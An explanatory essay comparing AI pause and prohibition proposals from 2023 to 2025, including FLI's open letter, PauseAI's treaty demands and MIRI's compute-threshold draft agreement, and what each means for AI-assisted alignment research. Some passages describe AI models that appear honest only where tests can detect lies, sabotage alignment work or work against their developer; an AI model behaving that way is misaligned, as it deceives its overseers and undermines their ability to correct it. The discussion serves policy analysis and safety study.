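# Where AI pause and prohibition proposals of 2023–2025 set their limits, and what each leaves for AI-assisted alignment research

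## What a halt line is and how to read one

An artificial intelligence (AI) pause or prohibition proposal is a plan under which the developers of the most capable AI systems would stop some part of their work, either for a set time or until certain conditions hold. Such proposals have multiplied since 2023, and they differ in their halt line, the point at which development must stop. Some set it at an amount of computation, some at the abilities of a particular model, and others at a kind of machine far beyond any that existed when the proposal was written. The exit condition is what must be true before anyone may lift the halt.

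Where a halt line is set affects safety research as well as how much danger the world faces. Some safety researchers hope to hand much of their work to AI systems, which would not be capable enough if the halt came early and might be impossible to trust if it came late.

### Five texts

Five texts from 2023 to 2025 show how widely halt lines can differ. They are only a selection. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews a growing number of proposals and adds a treaty of its own. The five texts were written for different purposes, which affects how much a reader can infer from a single word.

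The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter to all AI laboratories, with more than 31,000 signatures. Its benchmark is GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. The institute's staff concede in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that not every signatory fully agrees with the letter. PauseAI (2024), a citizens' movement, published a list of measures for a treaty, with specific numbers; four months later, PauseAI (2025) replaced one of its three tests for deciding which models the ban would cover. With its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, the Future of Life Institute wanted to show how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

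*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the only one of the five that resembles a legal text, with draft articles and a commentary. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research.

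Two of the halt lines in the table are measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), the number of arithmetic steps in a computation. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model.

| Date | Author | Kind of document | Halt line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Open letter | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| 9 October 2024, revised 4 February 2025 | PauseAI | Campaign demand | Training of general AI above 10^12 parameters, 10^25 FLOP or a set level of capability |
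| 3 April 2025 | Kokotajlo and colleagues | Fictional scenario | Signs that the leading company's newest model is working against it |
| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Public statement | Development of superintelligence |
| November 2025 | Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | Draft treaty | Training above 10^24 FLOP, plus some kinds of research |

The *AI 2027* scenario is the exception here because it is a forecast rather than a proposal. Its front page describes it as "not a recommendation or exhortation". In the ending written first, the race continues, which *AI 2027* considers the most plausible course. The second ending starts from the same branching point and follows a slowdown, in an attempt to find the most likely way that humans might stay in control. *AI 2027* favors slowing down over racing, but disowns many of the choices that people make in both endings.

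In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, as a recommendation. In it, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group wants a verified slowdown, with companies in several countries scaling up gradually. The 2025 slowdown ending is therefore useful as a detailed picture of a late halt, but it would be a mistake to cite it as the group's policy.

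### How companies make and run a model

A modern AI model is an artificial neural network, which uses a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The biggest models have hundreds of billions to trillions of these numbers. Engineers start an automatic process, called training, that adjusts the numbers, rather than choosing each one themselves.

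In the first large training run, the network predicts what comes next in an enormous quantity of text, piece by piece. After each prediction, the training software shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved it. Early on, the predictions are little more than reflexes, such as outputting "you" after "Pleased to meet". Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the network after roughly an internet's worth of text as encoding a great deal of knowledge and able to imitate almost any kind of author.

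Post-training is the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the network to respond to instructions, and they also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, people or programs score the attempts, and the software strengthens whatever led to high scores. Post-training changes the same weights as the earlier training, so the boundary between the two is a matter of convention. In the scenario, OpenBrain updates its models so often that the phrase "finishes training" stops meaning much, and it later chooses near-continuous reinforcement learning over new giant runs. Anyone who writes a limit on "a training run" therefore has to define where a run begins and ends.

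Inference is running a model that has already been trained. The weights don't change; a user sends in text and gets text back. A company can run many copies at once. The fictional company OpenBrain, for example, at one point uses 6 percent of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of a model, which write and test most of its code. This example illustrates why a ban on training differs greatly from a ban on inference. A ban on training freezes the set of models in the world but doesn't limit how much work people get out of them.

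### What FLOP measure and what they miss

One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. The FLOP count for a training run is the total number of operations it uses, while the FLOP per second that chip makers quote is a speed. Because the totals are huge, people write them as powers of ten, so 10^25 is ten times 10^24. *AI 2027* estimates that training took 3 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3 and 2 × 10^25 for its successor GPT-4, nearly seventy times as much.

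Drafters like this measure for practical reasons. A developer can calculate the total before a run starts, so a limit can apply before the model exists. Large runs also need thousands of expensive, specialized chips, which inspectors have some chance of finding. More computation has also usually produced a more capable model. When critics objected that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, the Future of Life Institute suggested a threshold and answered that most researchers regard total training computation as a good proxy for power, with the important qualification "currently".

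Capability can rise in at least three ways while the FLOP count stays fixed. The first is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and data that let each operation achieve more. If an ability takes 5 × 10^24 FLOP to produce and the limit is 10^24, a fivefold gain in training efficiency lets a developer produce it within the limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of recent AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computation.

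Another way is post-training, in which a developer adds skills to an existing model with further reinforcement learning. Whether those operations count toward the limit depends on how the drafters defined the total. A model can also give better answers without any change to its weights, often by writing out a long chain of reasoning first. Scher and colleagues point to OpenAI's o-series, a line of models that work this way, as an early sign that capability may come to depend less on giant training runs. They treat this as a threat to their own scheme and one reason to act soon.

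A limit on FLOP alone, then, slows the growth of capability without stopping it. Developers can count FLOP before a training run, but the count becomes a less reliable guide to danger over time. Capability is a more direct measure of the danger, but developers can test for it only once the model exists. Forecasts of what a run will produce are poor, and Scher and colleagues say that the field has no reliable way to predict when dangerous abilities will appear.

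### Alignment, and why AI might do the research

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. It is hard because developers can write down how a model should behave and reward behavior that fits the description, but they cannot inspect the network afterwards to check what it learned. Kokotajlo and colleagues give honesty as an example. A model that scores well on honesty tests may be robustly honest, or it may be honest only where the tests could detect dishonesty, and its behavior looks the same in both cases until circumstances change. Scher and colleagues add that nobody can give a model a particular goal by editing its weights by hand.

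Alignment research is the attempt to do better. In interpretability, researchers try to work out what a network's weights compute. Researchers also train small models to misbehave so they can test whether a proposed remedy works, and place models in staged situations where misconduct would seem to go unnoticed. Much of the work is writing code, running experiments and reading through the results, which AI systems can do.

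AI-assisted alignment research is alignment research in which AI systems do a substantial part of the work. It was the aim of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company has since disbanded. Scher and colleagues describe it as a key focus of Anthropic's Alignment Science team. They also observe that, as of late 2025, no company had published a detailed plan for it.

The case for it depends on models becoming really useful for alignment research before they become catastrophically dangerous. If they do, a halt line set between those two levels of ability gives researchers strong assistants while stopping development short of the danger. If the line is set lower, researchers have to manage with weaker tools and their own labor. If it is set higher, the halt comes too late. And if models become dangerous first, or become useful and dangerous at the same time, no halt line can provide the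 help and avoid the danger.

Both levels are less sharp than this picture suggests. A model may be an excellent programmer and a poor judge of which experiments are worth running, so it may become useful for some research tasks before others. The skills that help with alignment also help make AI more capable, and OpenBrain uses them mostly for that. Usefulness also depends on trust, because a misaligned assistant could sabotage its work, and Scher and colleagues doubt that early human-level systems would be either aligned or controllable. Still, the picture explains why two people who are equally afraid of superintelligence can want halts at very different points.

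### Six questions to put to a proposal

An invented clause might read, "No developer may train an AI model with more than 10^25 FLOP until experts agree that it is safe." Six questions show how much this clause leaves open, even though its number makes it look exact.

1. What do the drafters measure? It may be computation, the number of parameters, a test score, a description of abilities in words, or evidence about a model's conduct. The invented clause uses computation and so has the weakness of every FLOP limit: the same 10^25 will produce a stronger model in later years. It also fails to mention whether post-training counts.

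2. At what level do they set it? A text can contain several numbers, and only some of them are halt lines. Scher and colleagues would require approval and monitoring for training runs above 10^22 FLOP and forbid them above 10^24. PauseAI wants an international agency to approve runs above a size such as one billion parameters, a thousandth of the size at which its ban begins. In the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, crossing the computation threshold brings rigorous oversight, and a pause follows only if the overseers find the risks unacceptable.

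3. Which activities must stop? Training, research and inference are separate, and a proposal may stop any of them while leaving the others alone. Under the invented clause, researchers could go on improving algorithms and companies could run as many copies of their models as they liked. Scher and colleagues restrict research into better training methods for exactly this reason.

4. What triggers the halt? The level determines which systems a halt covers, and the trigger determines when the duty to stop begins. The 2023 open letter was a call to stop immediately. In the *AI 2027* slowdown, people act only after tests have turned up suspicious behavior, and then by a committee vote of six to four. A halt that waits for an event also needs machinery that is ready when the event comes. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI's Technical Governance Team call this machinery an "Off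 Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop on demand, and they keep it apart from the "Halt" itself. A government could build the first without having decided on the second.

5. What happens to models that already exist? The Future of Life Institute specified that its pause would not touch systems already on the market, and PauseAI expects almost all existing AI to remain legal. This makes the date of adoption as important as the wording, since each year of delay adds stronger models to the stock that a halt would leave in use. Scher and colleagues warn that once a model exists that could do catastrophic harm merely by running, controls on training are no longer enough. For alignment researchers the existing stock has another meaning: it is the AI help they would still have during a halt, and much depends on whether they may continue to post-train it.

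6. What ends the halt? The open letter had a minimum term of six months. The 2025 statement has two exit conditions, broad scientific consensus that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. PauseAI allows for the possibility that alignment has no solution, in which case its ban would be permanent. "Until experts agree", in the invented clause, identifies neither the experts nor the evidence that should persuade them. There is also a trap here for anyone drafting a limit. If people can meet the exit condition only through alignment research, and the halt forbids the experiments or the models which that research needs, then a temporary halt may have no way to end.

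## Reading a limit set at GPT-4: the 2023 open letter and PauseAI

The shortest way to specify a capability limit is to name a model that people can try for themselves. On 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. PauseAI adopted the same reference point, then later removed the model's name but kept the level. The two proposals set similar limits but differ much more in their conditions for ending the pause.

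### What "more powerful than GPT-4" covered

The letter does not define "more powerful", and within a month the Future of Life Institute had explained the phrase in three different ways. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), published nine days after the letter, restated the call as a pause on models "larger than GPT-4". But a larger model is not necessarily more powerful, since a smaller one with better training data can outperform it. Further down the same page, the institute suggested a threshold in training computation but gave no number.

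The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause*, a paper for governments, followed the letter on 12 April 2023. It makes seven recommendations but sets no threshold for a halt. It also no longer uses GPT-4 to define the paused work, which it describes as experiments meant to make "the most powerful systems developed to date" even larger and more general. The paper does propose a threshold above which a regulator would oversee a system, but it leaves future national agencies to set it.

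Any number would have rested on guesswork, because OpenAI had not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4. The institute's chart uses an estimate by Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch. A rival developer who wanted to stay below GPT-4's size would have had to guess what that size was.

An early draft of the letter, quoted in Wired's *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, included "the currently-being-trained GPT-5" in its call for a halt. An OpenAI spokesperson told Wired that the company was not training GPT-5. A note under the article mentions an error in the earlier draft, presumably this phrase. The final letter omits the phrase, so it identifies no training run that would have had to stop.

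Setting the limit at GPT-4 would also have let other companies catch up with OpenAI, which few people discussed. A ban on systems *more* powerful than GPT-4 permits systems exactly as powerful, so a company behind OpenAI could have spent the six months training its own equivalent while OpenAI could not train anything stronger. Whether that is a flaw depends on what worries the reader, because it would not raise the maximum level of capability in the world but would increase the number of companies at that level when the pause ended.

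The letter calls for a pause only on training. The Future of Life Institute said explicitly that it did not want a pause on AI development in general, and the letter does not limit inference or research into better algorithms. Some critics attacked a broader demand than the one in the letter. The R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause*, for example, describes the letter as a call to freeze both deployment and research.

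### What the six months were for

The institute wanted the pause to begin immediately, to be public and verifiable, and to include all key actors. If the companies did not arrange such a pause quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. The letter sets no deadline for the companies to act.

During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would together write safety protocols for designing and developing advanced AI, and outside experts would audit the protocols. Systems that followed them should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". This is the standard of proof in criminal law, and it is very demanding for a technology whose makers cannot inspect what a model has learned. The supporting footnote cites a much milder standard from the AI principles of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, which say that AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk". A system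 can meet the OECD's standard while leaving plenty of reasonable doubt about its safety, so an auditor would need to know which standard applied.

The other task was research, with developers turning from building larger models to making existing ones "more accurate, safe, interpretable, transparent, robust, aligned, trustworthy, and loyal". This involves a small contradiction, because the research the institute encouraged could make a model exceed the institute's own limit. After six months of such work, GPT-4 would be more accurate than it was in March 2023, and most users would call it more powerful. The word "larger" in the FAQ removes the problem, because post-training doesn't change the number of parameters. A limit on computation could bring the problem back if drafters counted post-training.

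In the policy paper, the Future of Life Institute put the number of full-time AI safety researchers worldwide at about 100, while AI had attracted nearly $100 billion of private investment in 2022. It called for more public funding for alignment, robustness and interpretability research. If governments set up national AI laboratories, it wanted at least 25 percent of the laboratories' resources to go to technical safety projects, which is the closest the paper comes to a numerical target. The institute treated AI as a subject for people to study and did not discuss, in the letter or the two documents that explain it, whether AI systems might do part of the research.

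The letter asked for a pause of "at least 6 months" but did not clearly say what would end it. Read strictly, it sets a minimum term and no exit condition, because nothing in it makes the restart depend on finished protocols. It does include a general principle that developers should build powerful systems only once people are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. Three weeks later, the institute's policy paper described the request as a pause *until* protocols were in place to ensure safety beyond a reasonable doubt. Such a pause could last for decades. Yet in September 2023 the institute marked the six-month anniversary as the letter's expiry. A company that had agreed to the letter's proposal in March could therefore have cited the institute to justify either resuming training in September or waiting much longer.

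### PauseAI's numbers and its change of wording

The October 2024 version of PauseAI's proposal was less vague because it defined a system more powerful than GPT-4 as one that meets any of three conditions, on size, computation or expected capability. PauseAI rewrote the proposal in February 2025.

| | 9 October 2024 | 4 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the demand | Pause training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" | Temporary pause on training "the most powerful general AI systems" |
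| Term that the three tests define | More powerful than GPT-4 | General AI models |
| Size | Over 10^12 parameters | Unchanged |
| Training computation | Over 10^25 FLOP | Unchanged |
| Expected capability | Beyond GPT-4 | Over 86% on the MMLU benchmark |
| Route to a treaty | A summit, then signature by all UN member states | A new and faster process, with the US and China, that no single country can veto |

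MMLU is a multiple-choice exam for language models in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. OpenAI had reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent. The new test therefore keeps the limit at almost the same level and only drops GPT-4's name, which makes the revision look more drastic than it is.

The new summary line is looser than the old one, though. "The most powerful" is a relative description that, read alone, would cover more advanced models each year, while the three tests beneath it are fixed. By early 2025 those tests no longer described only the most powerful systems. In December 2024 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had reported a score of 88.5 percent on MMLU for a model with 671 billion parameters, well under PauseAI's size limit. A politician who read only the summary would expect a ban on the next generation of models and miss that the tests would ban training many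 of the current ones.

In *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, PauseAI explains why it wants three tests. The capability test is meant to catch small models that are dangerous, though the group admits that it is tricky to enforce before a model exists. By the estimate in *AI 2027*, GPT-4 took about twice the computation that the computation test permits, so GPT-4 itself exceeds a limit meant for models more powerful than GPT-4.

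PauseAI's proposal exempts narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, because of their size. PauseAI says virtually all narrow models are small enough to fall below the tests' limits. It deliberately does not define "narrow" separately, because a very powerful image or video model might develop general abilities. A large enough medical model would therefore be banned, whatever its purpose.

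An international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would run the system. It would approve deployments after outside testing, approve new training runs above a much lower size, and hold regular meetings on safety research progress. To find secret runs, governments could track chips, monitor energy use, inspect data centers and reward whistleblowers. PauseAI expects economic sanctions to be enough against countries that break the treaty, but does not rule out military intervention in extreme cases. It also has a route that needs no treaty. According to its *Theory of Change*, nearly all chips for AI training depend on three companies, Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and a halt at any one of them would halt the industry.

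Beyond restricting training, PauseAI would limit progress in computer hardware and the publication of more efficient training algorithms and improvements in how models run. It wants these limits because training gets cheaper every year, and it expects that a potentially superintelligent model may eventually cost a few thousand dollars to train. Inspectors who look for large data centers would not detect training at that price.

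### When PauseAI would lift the ban

PauseAI rejects a fixed term and would end the pause once people know how to build such systems safely and can keep them under democratic control. The group's other documents state the first condition in several versions, some stricter than others. In its article on how a pause might go wrong, PauseAI would accept a broad consensus that developers know how to build frontier AI safely, but a few paragraphs later it would resume development when "provably safe AI" becomes possible. PauseAI's *FAQ* also uses the provable safety version. A survey could establish whether experts agree, but nobody knows how to produce a proof that a large neural network is safe, so if PauseAI means "provably" literally, the ban could easily be permanent.

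PauseAI Global's newer charter, from March 2026, is less strict than the proposal, which provides for a permanent ban. In the charter, PauseAI Global (2026) describes the aim as a pause until binding international safety standards are in place, and adds that it is not asking for a permanent stop. Governments could meet that condition by signing a treaty, even if alignment remained unsolved. The charter is an introduction for newcomers, so the proposal is probably the better guide to what the group would accept, but a negotiator who wanted to end a pause early would quote the charter.

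PauseAI's call for democratic control began as the principle that superintelligence is too powerful for any one company or country to control. By April 2026 PauseAI had turned this into a procedure under which a sufficiently large coalition of countries could veto the deployment of a superhuman AI system, even after it had been found safe. The coalition could object to details such as the system's instructions or the values its developers had given it. This fully separates the two conditions for ending the pause, safety and democratic control, for the first time. Alignment researchers could finish their work and the system might still stay switched off because countries disagreed about whose values it should have.

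The public demand has meanwhile become simpler. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Matilda da Rui and Fournes call for a pause on advanced general-purpose AI development without specifying a model or a numerical limit. They say they would give up the pause for a better instrument, and argue that a movement cannot rally behind a carefully hedged set of policies.

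### PauseAI on using AI to solve alignment

PauseAI mentions AI-assisted alignment research mostly as something that OpenAI believes in. A PauseAI flyer says OpenAI's official plan is to use future AI systems to solve the alignment problem, and two sentences later concludes that no one has a serious plan. In its FAQ, PauseAI summarizes the company's strategy as getting to superintelligence first because a pause is impossible, and objects that OpenAI does not believe it has solved alignment. This is a fair objection to racing ahead, but it does not address the more modest proposal of stopping at a model that is useful for research and still controllable.

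PauseAI does respond to a related objection, that researchers need to work on advanced models to learn how to make them safe. It answers that the agency could approve certain training runs above the limit, provided that somebody can assure their safety, so that researchers could learn from bigger systems. This is somewhat circular, because the runs are supposed to supply the knowledge that would justify approving them. It might work in small steps, if evidence from one model were good enough to show that a slightly larger one would be safe. If it fails, PauseAI suggests using other technologies to augment human intelligence, which would produce smarter human alignment researchers instead of artificial ones.

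### GPT-4 as a yardstick

Naming a model had advantages in 2023. Anyone with a subscription could use GPT-4 to get a sense of what the limit meant, which nobody can do with 10^25 FLOP. An inspector could give GPT-4 and a new model the same tasks and compare the answers. The drafters also did not have to settle at what level AI becomes catastrophic, which experts strongly disagree about. They could propose going no further for now than a level the world was already living with. PauseAI accepts that this leaves a wide margin. It does not consider GPT-4 an existential threat and thinks most of the next models probably won't be one either, but it wants to stop early because nobody can tell in advance which model will be.

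Comparing a model with GPT-4 is difficult because capability is not one quantity. Suppose a new model beats GPT-4 by ten points on a programming test and loses by ten points on a medical one. Whether it is "more powerful" depends on how much weight each test gets. Once someone chooses the weights, the limit is a score on those tests, with the pass mark taken from GPT-4's results. PauseAI made this choice by switching to a single exam, MMLU. A score of 86 percent is clear and repeatable, but the exam mostly measures knowledge and reveals little about whether a model can carry out a long research project or break into a computer network. A developer could also train a model that is weak on exam questions but strong at those tasks.

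A limit set at GPT-4 also becomes harder to enforce as it ages. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite, matching GPT-4's abilities would take about a ninth of the original computation after two years and a twenty-seventh after three. Only a handful of companies could reach the limit in 2023, as the institute's staff emphasized when they described the pause as affecting a very small pool of actors. The same limit applies to far more developers every year, which gives inspectors more work. GPT-4 also becomes harder to use as a reference, because OpenAI updated it several times under the same name and removed it from ChatGPT in April 2025.

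The most serious effect of the limit's age is that it now falls well below the frontier. In March 2023, a halt at GPT-4 would have frozen the frontier where it stood. If existing systems stayed in use today, as the Future of Life Institute wanted, companies could keep selling models far stronger than GPT-4 while the law forbade anyone to train a new model that was weaker than those but still stronger than GPT-4. The rule would still serve its main purpose of preventing further progress, but it would be much harder to defend to a developer whose forbidden model is less capable than a product already on sale. Anyone reviving the letter's approach would have to name a newer model or say what should happen to everything released since GPT-4.

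### Objections, replies and what followed

The complaint that got the most attention in 2023 was about competition. Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, set it out in *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the debate. If the United States paused and China did not, China would catch up. A similar problem would arise within a country, because the companies that care most about safety would be the most likely to comply. The Future of Life Institute replied that six months is too short for others to catch up, and that nobody wins by building a system they cannot control. The first point is reasonable for a short pause, but it gets weaker with every month beyond six. PauseAI cannot use it, because it wants an indefinite halt. It accepts that a country which pauses alone may hand the lead to a less cooperative one, which is why it puts so much weight on a treaty.

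Others doubted that anyone could check compliance. Wired noted that the letter asks for a verifiable pause without suggesting how to verify it. Two weeks later, the institute's policy paper partly addressed this by proposing that governments monitor computing in data centers and that chips alert regulators to unauthorized large runs. None of these systems existed, and building them would have taken longer than the pause.

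A third worry is that capabilities might jump when the pause ends, faster than they would have without one, because developers could use all the hardware improvements made in the meantime at once. PauseAI quotes the researcher Nora Belrose, who calculated that if the price-performance of AI chips keeps doubling every two and a half years, hardware would be 16 times better after a ten-year pause and 256 times better after a twenty-year pause. PauseAI takes this seriously and would also pause relevant hardware progress. It adds that nobody should lift the ban before they know how to build safe AI on the new hardware. That solves the problem only if governments can keep the pause in place until then. If it collapsed for political reasons after ten years, capabilities could jump before anyone knew how to make the new systems safe.

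Some researchers thought the letter focused too much on future risks. Ken Holstein, who studies human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon University, asked the institute to remove his name a day after signing, as scientists argued over which demands were best. The institute's staff replied that present harms such as discrimination and misinformation also deserve work, and that the two concerns are compatible. When asked for a precedent, they cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on rules for recombinant DNA research after halting some experiments. The example is encouraging but only loosely comparable, since the biologists were not racing each other to sell a product.

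In its policy paper, the institute conceded that governments might not complete its recommendations within the six-month pause, but argued that a pause would at least "hold the moving target still" while they began.

No pause followed the open letter, although more than 1,100 people had signed it by 29 March, including the heads of the AI companies Stability AI and Conjecture, as Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had already spent more than six months on the safety and alignment of GPT-4 after training it. By 30 May, the Future of Life Institute (2023) saw "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown", and thought that competition had intensified.

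The letter had more effect on the debate. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023) listed hearings in the US Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and a stricter draft of the European Union's AI law, though it did not show how much of this the letter had caused. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, was less impressed, saying that no new laws had passed and no major company had committed to openness about its training data. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, recalled that he had supported the letter to make experts' fears known and to see how people responded, purposes for which a vague but memorable limit at GPT-4 was good enough.

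PauseAI is still trying to build the support a binding version would need. In 2026, da Rui and Fournes counted organized groups in more than 15 countries, and the groups' largest protest, in London, had drawn 300 people.

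## Reading a limit set in computation: MIRI's draft agreement

Unlike the 2023 open letter, the November 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets a numerical limit, and most of its fifteen articles cover how governments could check that nobody exceeds it. The United States and China would lead, together forming an Executive Council that acts by consensus, while a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections and update the technical rules. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses and leave many details to unwritten annexes.

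Article I bans the development of superintelligence "by any means". The agreement defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, so the definition depends on what a system could do to people rather than on how many tasks it does better than they do. No inspector could safely test for that ability, so Scher and colleagues have the coalition presume that anyone who trains a model beyond the limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence.

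### The three thresholds

The draft has three thresholds, at 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. The middle one applies only to post-training, which in this draft includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement.

| Size of the run | Training a new model | Post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Free | Free |
| 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval | Banned |
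| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | Banned |

To get approval, a developer first gives the technical body access to all the training code and data, with an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve the run in writing, on site, and either side may refuse or demand changes. Article IV does not require them to give a reason, so each government could block every medium-sized AI project in the other's country. During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if the model's abilities or behavior look worrying.

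Approved training runs may use only whitelisted techniques. In a companion post on how it chose the thresholds, MIRI explains that developers could use algorithms that predate the agreement but not newer ones. The whitelist also helps detect forbidden research, because an unfamiliar method in the training code would suggest that such research had taken place.

Under the draft, a developer calculates both the number of operations actually performed and the equivalent number at 16-bit precision, and the higher figure counts. Developers therefore can't lower their count by using lower-precision arithmetic, in which numbers are shorter and chips perform more operations per second.

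By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had released the weights of many of them. Governments couldn't stop people from running those released models, but Scher and colleagues think governments could use the post-training limit to stop people from improving them substantially. The limit, 10^23 FLOP, is about half a percent of the compute estimated to have been used to train GPT-4.

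Article IV's limits apply to each run, and it has no rule on whether successive runs count together. On a literal reading, a developer could post-train a model a hundred times at just under 10^22 FLOP, report none of it, and use almost ten times the post-training limit in total. But the agreement defines a training run as "any computational process" that optimizes a model's parameters, which might let a strict inspector treat the whole series as one run. Anyone reusing this text should probably add a cumulative limit for each model to remove the ambiguity.

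### Why count operations, and why stop at 10^24

Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability directly. That would take reliable forecasts of what a training run will produce.

Developers can forecast quite well from small experiments how a model's error in predicting text falls as they add computation. But to use these forecasts for a treaty, somebody would have to show which level of error corresponds to which real-world ability, such as running an AI research project. The forecasts also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, and MIRI points out that both are improving quickly. If a halt did freeze them, forecasting might become easier, but the drafters have to choose a number before that happens.

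MIRI admits that its choice of thresholds is a gamble. It is betting that nobody can build superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP using the algorithms and data available when the agreement starts, and that secret research afterwards won't make 10^22 FLOP enough, since nobody monitors runs below that level.

The ban starts below the amount of computation used to train frontier models at the time. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^24. A training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars, very little by industry standards. MIRI did not think the frontier models of 2025 were dangerous in the relevant sense, so it deliberately left a margin. It compares the situation to driving in fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right choice is to brake.

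Part of the margin allows for delay, because MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect one or two years after the draft. By then, algorithmic progress would make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP more capable than its 2025 equivalent. MIRI also thought frontier models might already be close to some dangerous abilities. AI companies had begun to say they couldn't rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons.

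MIRI is concerned about superintelligence and other unacceptably dangerous AI. It hopes that the danger starts somewhere above the best existing models, and would in principle accept better ones if it knew how far above. In negotiations, good evidence about where the danger starts could therefore persuade MIRI to raise the limit. The same evidence would not persuade someone who wanted to freeze AI at its present level to protect jobs, because even a slightly better model could put more people out of work.

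Scher and colleagues cite arms treaties as precedent for setting limits below what countries already have. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 led the United States and the Soviet Union to retire more than four thousand nuclear warheads. The comparison is limited because this agreement would leave existing models that exceed the limit in use and forbid people to train new ones like them.

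### Far below the thresholds in law

A reader of MIRI's post objected that the limit is far lower than any threshold in current law. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP to identify general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, and California's SB 53 uses 10^26 to define a frontier model. The ban would start at a tenth of the European figure and a hundredth of the Californian one. The reader expected politicians to dismiss the proposal on the grounds that regulators don't even regard such models as frontier AI.

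These numbers understate the gap, because the two laws allow training above their thresholds and only give the developer extra duties, such as assessing and reporting risks. The closer equivalent in MIRI's draft is the 10^22 threshold for approval and monitoring, which is a thousand times lower than the European figure and ten thousand times lower than the Californian one.

The same reader suspected that lawmakers had chosen their thresholds for political feasibility rather than safety. MIRI agreed, and said its post could be useful to regulators because it had concentrated on the safety analysis. That analysis supports staying well below models that people already consider safe, but it doesn't single out 10^24, and someone could use the same reasoning to defend a limit three times higher or lower. It also doesn't make a strict limit more politically feasible. The reader was more hopeful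 about the politics, and thought the public might come to want something stricter as governments reconsidered their own AI rules.

Another commenter took the uncertainty in the opposite direction, suggesting that superintelligence might need only 10^20 FLOP, which one good chip could supply in little more than a day. No government could enforce a limit that low, so the commenter would base the limit on what governments can enforce. MIRI gave enforceability less weight. It accepts that a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips, but chose the lower limit.

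### What sixteen chips can do

A limit on operations is hard to enforce if people can run them in private, so Article V requires every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip that the draft uses as a unit, so a cluster of other chips is measured by the number of H100s that would match its speed.

The number 16 comes from working out how long a small cluster would need to reach each threshold. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, and about twice as many at 8-bit precision (FP8). In practice chips spend part of their time waiting for data, and Scher and colleagues assume that they reach 50 percent of their top speed, which they consider realistic but optimistic. The doubling and the halving cancel out:

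16 chips × 989 × 10^12 × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second

Dividing each threshold by this speed gives the time the cluster needs.

| Threshold | Seconds | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 6.3 × 10^5 | 7.3 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | 6.3 × 10^6 | 73 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | 6.3 × 10^7 | 2 years |

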